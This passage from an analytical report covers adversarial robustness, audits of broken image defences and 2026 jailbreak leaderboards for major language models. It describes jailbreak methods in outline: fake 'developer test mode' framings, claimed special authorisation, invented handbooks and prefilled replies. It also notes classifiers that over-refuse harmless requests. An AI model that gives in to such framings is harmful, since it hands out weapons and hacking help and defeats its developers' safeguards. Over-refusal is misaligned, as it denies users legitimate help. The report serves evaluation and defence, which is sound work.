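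A larger study, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), compared four robust ImageNet models with people. It used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures that two of the models classified differently. Ten of the 60 participants saw each picture and chose between the two models' answers. Each of the four models agreed with people about half the time.

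The average had to be 50% because the two models always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them agreed with each person. The results for 17 other robust models, which were not used to create the pictures, are more informative. Those models agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, so robust training had not made the models' categories match people's.

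### Why proven guarantees stay small

The scores so far are upper bounds on robust accuracy, whereas a certified defence gives a lower bound. RobustBench lists one network, from 2020, with a provable robust accuracy of 32.2%. Attacks reduce the network's measured accuracy to 32.6%, so the proof covers almost every image it still classifies correctly under attack. But the network has only five layers, and its accuracy on clean images is 44.7%, less than half that of an ordinary network.

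One way to prove robustness is to calculate the lowest and highest value that each number inside the network could take under any permitted change. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, no permitted change can alter the answer.

These ranges are usually too wide. For example, if one number can lie between −1 and 1 and another is always its opposite, their sum is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two ranges separately puts it between −2 and 2. Such errors build up from layer to layer. Developers can train a network to keep its ranges narrow, but this restricts what it can learn and lowers its accuracy.

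Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote among noisy copies of an image, works with larger networks. Its guarantee covers any change whose overall size is below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here σ is the strength of the noise on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and *p* is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts that share into a number of standard deviations. The overall size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

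If σ is 0.25 and all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, *p* is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and *R* is about 0.95. But an attacker who changes all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 makes a change of size 1.74. Raising *R* to that size would require a σ of about 0.46, nearly half the range from black to white. With that much noise, the network would misclassify many more images.

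A proof that a neural network is robust can be wrong if the software that checks it has bugs. He and colleagues found bugs in three established programs of this kind, according to Talluri.

### How a weak defence can look strong

Most published defences had no proof of robustness. Many looked strong because of gradient masking, which hides the gradient without removing the input changes that cause errors.

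Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the network receives it. Raising a value from 0.14 to 0.141 has no effect, because both round to 0.1. The gradient is therefore zero, and an attack that follows it never changes the image. The tester records that every attack failed. But raising the same value by 0.02, which is within the limit of 8/255, makes it round to 0.2. An attacker who accounts for the rounding can look for jumps like this, and enough of them can change the label.

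Randomness and coding errors can hide the gradient too, sometimes without the developers noticing. Carlini took part in the four best-known audits of image defences, three of which dealt largely with this problem.

| Year | What the auditors examined | How many fell | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 detectors of altered images | 10 | Tests seldom included attackers who were also trying to evade the detector |
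| 2018 | 9 defences accepted at ICLR, a leading conference | 7, one of them only partly | Gradient masking |
| 2020 | 13 defences from three leading conferences | 13 | Adaptive attacks that were missing or too weak, often because of gradient masking |
| 2024 | SABRE, from a leading security conference | 1 | Gradient masking and no adaptive attack |

Carlini worked with David Wagner on the 2017 audit, and Anish Athalye joined them for the 2018 audit. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two ICLR defences without masked gradients.

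Testing had improved by the time of the 2020 audit. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, says that ten of the thirteen papers included a serious attempt to break their own defence. Developers had learned that they needed adaptive attacks but not how to design strong ones. He also blames a shortage of expert reviewers. Each of the three main machine learning conferences was receiving 50 to 100 papers on defences, so some were bound to reach reviewers who did not know how to check the tests.

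SABRE, which filters images before a network classifies them, came out six years after the ICLR audit. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini reports that robust accuracy fell to 0% after he corrected one line of their test code that had been hiding the useful gradient.

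The developers revised the defence three times, and each time he broke it again with another very small change. The last version scored 4% under attack, while random guessing would score 10%. The developers told him that SABRE was meant to resist only the attacks in their paper.

SABRE's original results contained clear warning signs. In one test, the attacker could change pixel values by up to half their range, which is enough to turn any picture plain grey. No classifier can do better than guessing on plain grey pictures, but SABRE seemed to get about 93% right. On voice commands, it was 84% accurate without an attack and up to 96% accurate under attack. Carlini gave GPT-4 a checklist and images of the results, and it spotted both problems. The conference's reviewers had missed them or let them pass.

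### How many defences added lasting robustness

The four audits examined 33 defences and broke 31. This 94% failure rate can't be generalised to all defences, because the auditors chose ones that seemed interesting or instructive, and SABRE probably attracted attention for its impossible results. If the split between attack and defence papers in August 2026 is typical, researchers have posted more than 6,000 papers on defences, and the audits covered about half of one percent of them.

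On the other hand, a random sample of defences might have done even worse, because most of the audited ones had passed review at leading conferences. Carlini notes that many others have obvious flaws and never get that far.

Results on RobustBench look much better. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network is outscored by 78 of the other 97 entries, though four of the 97 score below 2%, including two from leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. But this sample is also selective, because Croce and colleagues restricted which kinds of model could enter, and most entries are variations on adversarial training. Many also beat the 2017 network by using more data. Judging by their dates, only about ten entries set a record when they appeared.

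According to Talluri, a study tested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack and, in all but one case, found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference was often more than ten points. Many defences were therefore weaker than their developers had claimed, but not useless.

These samples suggest that variations on adversarial training often helped a little and that other defences seldom survived a determined attack. They cannot show what share of papers added lasting robustness. Measuring that would require attacking a random sample of defences, each equally hard, which would take a great deal of expert time.

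AI agents may make this practical. In a 2025 test by Carlini and colleagues, the best agent broke 13% of defences when working with real research code, and a stronger model broke 21%, Talluri reports. Models have become much better at programming since then.

### The methods that lasted

Adversarial training is the main practical achievement. Nine years after Mądry and colleagues' paper, the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench all build on adversarially trained networks. Researchers have since found better loss functions, network designs and sources of images, but they have kept the basic cycle of attacking the network and then adjusting its weights.

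Researchers also learned how to recognise a bad test. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published guidance that recommends checking that a many-step attack works better than a single-step one, and trying at least one attack that does not use the gradient. Carlini used the same guidance to list SABRE's faults. Readers can often use such checks to find a problem from the published results alone.

A shared leaderboard also makes corrections visible. One defence from 2021 scored 71.3% under AutoAttack, but a more specific attack lowered its score to 64.2%. RobustBench lists both figures and ranks the defence by the lower one. The defence would have held the record until 2024 if it had been ranked by the higher figure.

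Developers can now also estimate how much more computing during training will improve a network's robustness before they train it. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate, for example, that a network half the most efficient size can reach the same loss with only about 10% more computing during training. The smaller network would then need less computing each time it was used. Researchers could not have made this calculation in 2017, when they had only just found a way to train networks that held up under attack.

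## Whether developers who invest more get more robust models

RobustBench lets anyone compare defences for image classifiers on the same test. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI published a similar comparison for jailbreaks, covering the leading models of four companies. FAR.AI's comparison can be used to test whether careful developers' models are clearly harder to break than those of careless developers, as we would expect if companies' neglect is to blame.

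### Four models under the same attacks

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Security Leaderboard* how FAR.AI built its attacks from 67 simple jailbreak techniques, collected mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. FAR.AI reworded them because companies tend to block the exact prompts that circulate in public. Twenty-three of the techniques carry the harmful request, for example by asking the model to fill in the missing parts of an invented technical handbook. The rest make the attack stronger, disguise the request or ask a follow-up question. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, of which FAR.AI tried 1,000 chosen at random and 500 chosen by one experienced attacker.

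The harmful requests covered five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it passed two shorter tests and then worked on at least three quarters of the 72 requests in one subject.

| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
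|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The average cost is the money FAR.AI spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, so it spent about $3,700 to find Grok's 63. But an attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for someone who tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and otherwise goes on to test it on 103 requests in total:

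$$\text{cost}=c\,\big[8+s\,(103-8)\big]\,m\,r$$

Here *c* is the price of one attempt, *s* is the share of combinations that pass the short test, and *m* is the number of combinations the attacker expects to try before one passes both tests. The correction *r* raises the cost if many successful combinations are near-copies, because the attacker then has fewer distinct ways to succeed. Suppose an attempt costs 20 cents, 10% of combinations pass the short test, one in 50 passes both, and there are no near-copies. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per combination, or 875 in all, and spends $175.

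By this measure, a universal jailbreak cost between $102 and $206 for Grok and between $307 and $581 for Gemini, excluding biology, where the search found none. The two measures differ on which subject was weakest. For hacking with Grok, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives a price of $24, the lowest of any Grok subject, while the second measure gives $206, the highest of Grok's four prices. The dollar figures are therefore unreliable for small differences, but the models rank in the same order on both measures.

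The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit. If 0.3% of all combinations worked against a model, a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one that worked about 95% of the time. FAR.AI found none that worked against Claude or GPT, so the true share for those models is probably below 0.3%, compared with 6.3% for Grok and 1.8% for Gemini.

Three automated judges scored the replies for helpfulness, relevance and harmful detail. In a check of 600 replies, their verdicts matched people's 89% of the time. They missed 24% of the real jailbreaks but rarely flagged a harmless reply, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely too low than too high.

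FAR.AI did not use attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which Timm and colleagues say can be especially effective against the most robust models. AISI, which does use them, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of its testing. Failing to deploy known defences could explain why Grok was much easier to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not why experts could still break GPT-5.6 Sol.

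### Biology and hacking in the same model

Comparisons between companies are hard to interpret because their models differ in many ways. FAR.AI's results also allow a comparison within each model. Timm and colleagues sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak and recorded how many the company's service blocked before the model answered.

| Model | Biology requests blocked | Cost of a universal jailbreak for biology | Hacking requests blocked | Cost of a universal jailbreak for hacking |
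|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82% | Over $14,200 | 0% | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | Over $14,200 | 0% | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | Over $14,200 | 100% | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | Over $14,200 | 88% | Over $14,200 |

Google and SpaceXAI had filters that blocked most biology requests, and the random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in their models. Their services blocked none of the hacking requests, and hacking was easy to unlock. Each company made both decisions about the same model, so neither the model's ability nor the company's skill can explain why biology was harder to unlock than hacking.

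Judging errors may partly explain the result for biology, where the judges missed a third of the real jailbreaks. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. But the judges also missed 27% of the jailbreaks for explosives, and FAR.AI still found universal jailbreaks there for both Grok and Gemini.

Defences other than filters that act before the model answers can also work. OpenAI's service blocked fewer than 2% of the requests about chemical weapons, yet no jailbreak in the test was universal for that subject. Either the model refused or another safeguard stopped the reply. Grok's service blocked 39% of the chemical requests, but chemistry was still its cheapest subject to jailbreak by the second cost measure.

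The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3, the previous version, and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. SpaceXAI had apparently improved its protection for biology and left the rest much as it was.

### A minimum standard made from existing defences

FAR.AI published a minimum standard along with the leaderboard. It requires that no listed jailbreak, and no combination of them that a cheap automated search can find, reliably gets a model to help with hacking or mass-casualty weapons. Timm and colleagues say that developers can meet it with publicly known defences that other companies already use. These include filters on requests and replies, monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal signals, and training the model to put its developer's instructions before the user's.

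The results for Claude and GPT support the claim that developers can meet the standard. They don't show which defence stopped which attack, because FAR.AI tested the systems from outside. The standard is deliberately low, and FAR.AI warns that a model can meet it and still be insecure.

Meeting it may take longer than the phrase "existing defences" suggests. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July. Timm and colleagues think both companies' current safeguards took more than a year of repeated testing and repair. A competitor can read about linear probes in a published paper but has to train its own, find attacks to test them with and adjust them until they stop blocking ordinary customers. Google and SpaceXAI had already done some of this for biology, so their lack of similar protection against hacking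 is harder to excuse.

Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, has studied adversarial robustness for a decade. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he doubted until recently that effective defences against this kind of misuse were possible.

### An old jailbreak against a new DeepSeek model

The clearest case of a known weakness left in place comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine of FAR.AI tested its model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused all of them when asked directly, but a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous model, V3.2, worked on every request without changes.

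That attack told the model it was in a developer's test mode with no restrictions, and took about 15 minutes to prepare. Two others took 45 minutes and two and a half hours, and each succeeded 99.6% of the time. One claimed that the user had special authorisation, and the other wrote the beginning of the model's reply so that the model seemed to have already judged the request safe. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming.

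DeepSeek cannot fix downloaded copies of its open models, but Struppek and colleagues ran their attacks through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added filters or blocked a jailbreak that was already public. DeepSeek also had warning, since Fortune (2025) had reported 15 months earlier that its R1 model failed to block any of the 50 jailbreak prompts in a test by researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania.

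DeepSeek's models were less capable than the best American ones, but this doesn't explain the result well. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. That puts it level with the leading models of about August 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI had already deployed layered safeguards.

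### Break rates in a public contest

FAR.AI used a fixed set of attacks, while participants in Gray Swan's public contests can change their approach after every failure. In the contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, Gray Swan ranked 24 models by the share of attempts that broke them. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, at 0.3% of attempts, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%.

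If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

| Attempts | At 0.3% per attempt | At 11.4% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 3% | 70% |
| 100 | 26% | Almost 100% |

An attacker would need about 231 attempts for an even chance of succeeding against GPT-6.1 Terra and six against Nemotron. The difference matters if a company bans accounts after a few suspicious messages, but less if attackers can keep trying indefinitely.

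Attempts in a contest are unlikely to be independent, because skill varies and people reuse what works. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model. If 1% of participants knew a trick that worked on GPT-6.1 Terra 30% of the time and nobody else had any success, the average would still be 0.3% per attempt. But 99% of participants would fail however often they tried, and the rest would almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts, so the 26% in the table would be wrong for both groups. Gray Swan also counts each message as an attempt, although several harmless messages may set up one that succeeds.

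A test by Arena, a company best known for ranking AI models by users' votes, gives an idea of how far off the formula can be. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena gave 15 open models 735 dangerous requests taken from real conversations and ran each request five times. The most compliant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs. If the runs had been independent, it would have complied at least once with about 95% of the requests, but it did so with only 68.3%. A model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse it again. However, Arena did not change the wording between runs, and an attacker who did might succeed more often.

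Gray Swan sells safeguards as well as tests, so it benefits commercially if unprotected models look easy to break. Its website lists prompt injection results for Nemotron, the easiest model to break in the contest, under the name of its own product Cygnet. Its clients include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for another of its contests that autumn. This doesn't prove that the rankings are biased, and the models were anonymous to participants, but results from FAR.AI and government testers are a useful check.

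Gray Swan and FAR.AI do agree that Google's models were easier to break than OpenAI's, although by a much smaller factor in Gray Swan's own tests, which used newer models. In those tests, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. For biological weapons, the rates were 6.2% and 2.9%.

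### Other explanations for the differences

AISI found that ability explained little of the variation in robustness. This finding and the differences within Grok and Gemini are evidence against the idea that more capable models are more robust because they recognise attacks more easily. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, found in July that the latest leading models had become similar in ability but not in security. Their average performance was mostly between 38% and 53%, while their scores on F5 Labs' security index ranged from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5.

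A model can also look robust because it refuses too much, and FAR.AI's leaderboard doesn't measure how often a model turns away harmless requests. This is a concern for Claude Fable 5, whose service blocked all of FAR.AI's unaltered harmful requests. Anthropic says it gave Fable 5's classifiers a larger safety margin than those of earlier models, which means they also block more harmless requests. A competitor might reasonably decide that its customers wouldn't accept this. But a company would have to be very averse to false alarms to let through all the hacking requests in FAR.AI's test for that reason, since they were chosen to have little or no legitimate use.

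The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) accounts for over-refusal. It gives models harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm, then combines the share of harmful requests they refuse with the share of harmless ones they answer. Refusing harmful requests counts for more, but a model that refuses everything cannot get the top score. One of the index's five tests checks whether models still refuse under common jailbreak techniques. The index judges a whole product more fairly than a count of jailbreaks alone, but the combined score is a weaker guide to how a model would hold up against a determined attacker.

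The index is less suitable for comparing developers' efforts. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, with any filters in place, but runs open models on its own computers without safety classifiers. This is realistic, since users can remove the classifiers, but it means the index excludes any filters that an open model's developer uses on its own service, however much the developer spent on them.

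Open weights therefore explain part of the gap between open and closed models, but not the differences among open models. In Arena's test, compliance ranged from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, made by the American company Thinking Machines, to 44.2% for MiniMax. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro complied 8.4% of the time. The test used dangerous requests without an added jailbreak, so it measured how well developers had trained their models to refuse more than how well the refusals withstood attack. *Illusory Safety* (2025) found that users could also weaken the safeguards of closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through services that let customers train the models further.

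Secrecy may help the companies that are ahead. They describe their defences in papers but keep secret the details of their filters and many of the attacks they have found, so competitors have to rediscover them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a common system for rating jailbreaks, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Better sharing might have helped Google or SpaceXAI, but it would not have made much difference to DeepSeek, whose weakness was already on social media.

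How robust a model appears can also depend on the test. On older published jailbreaks, the cloud company Ubicloud gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro a score of 93.5, close to the 100 it gave Claude Opus 4.8, yet FAR.AI could jailbreak DeepSeek's model almost every time. On Ubicloud's prompt injection test, DeepSeek's model scored 59 and Claude scored 100. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models. FAR.AI's leaderboard uses the same attacks on all four of its models, so their results can be compared with each other, but not directly with those from its DeepSeek test or Gray Swan's contest.

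### What is known about investment

No developer seems to publish how much it spends on safeguards, so nobody can compare spending with robustness directly. The available evidence is remarks by people who test the models. Kahn reports that in Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, participants broke some Chinese open models within minutes. OpenAI and Anthropic had put in "significantly more money and attention", and their models took many hours to break, although skilled participants could usually do it within about a day.

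Davies describes a similar range. In 2025, his team at AISI took about 30 minutes to jailbreak some companies' latest models and about five hours to jailbreak others. He attributes the difference to targeted investment, as AISI's report did, but gives no budgets. Without budget figures, people risk reasoning in a circle by concluding that a company must have invested heavily because its model is hard to break.

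A company's total wealth predicts little about how robust its models are. Google is far richer than Anthropic, yet the random search found 18 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5. A company's choice of what to protect seems to matter more than how much it could spend, which fits the pattern of strong filters for biology and none for hacking.

How quickly a weak developer catches up could be better evidence. Grok 4.3 scored 16.25 in the July edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, and in a later edition the newer Grok 4.7 High scored 93.31 and ranked third. Some of this gain may not be real. The index is unstable (GPT-5.5's score rose 13 points in one month), and "High" probably refers to a setting that gives the model more time to reason, which generally makes jailbreaking harder. If FAR.AI's attacks also failed against the newer Grok, the older one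 would most likely have been weak because its developer neglected robustness, since a company is unlikely to solve a hard research problem within a few months.
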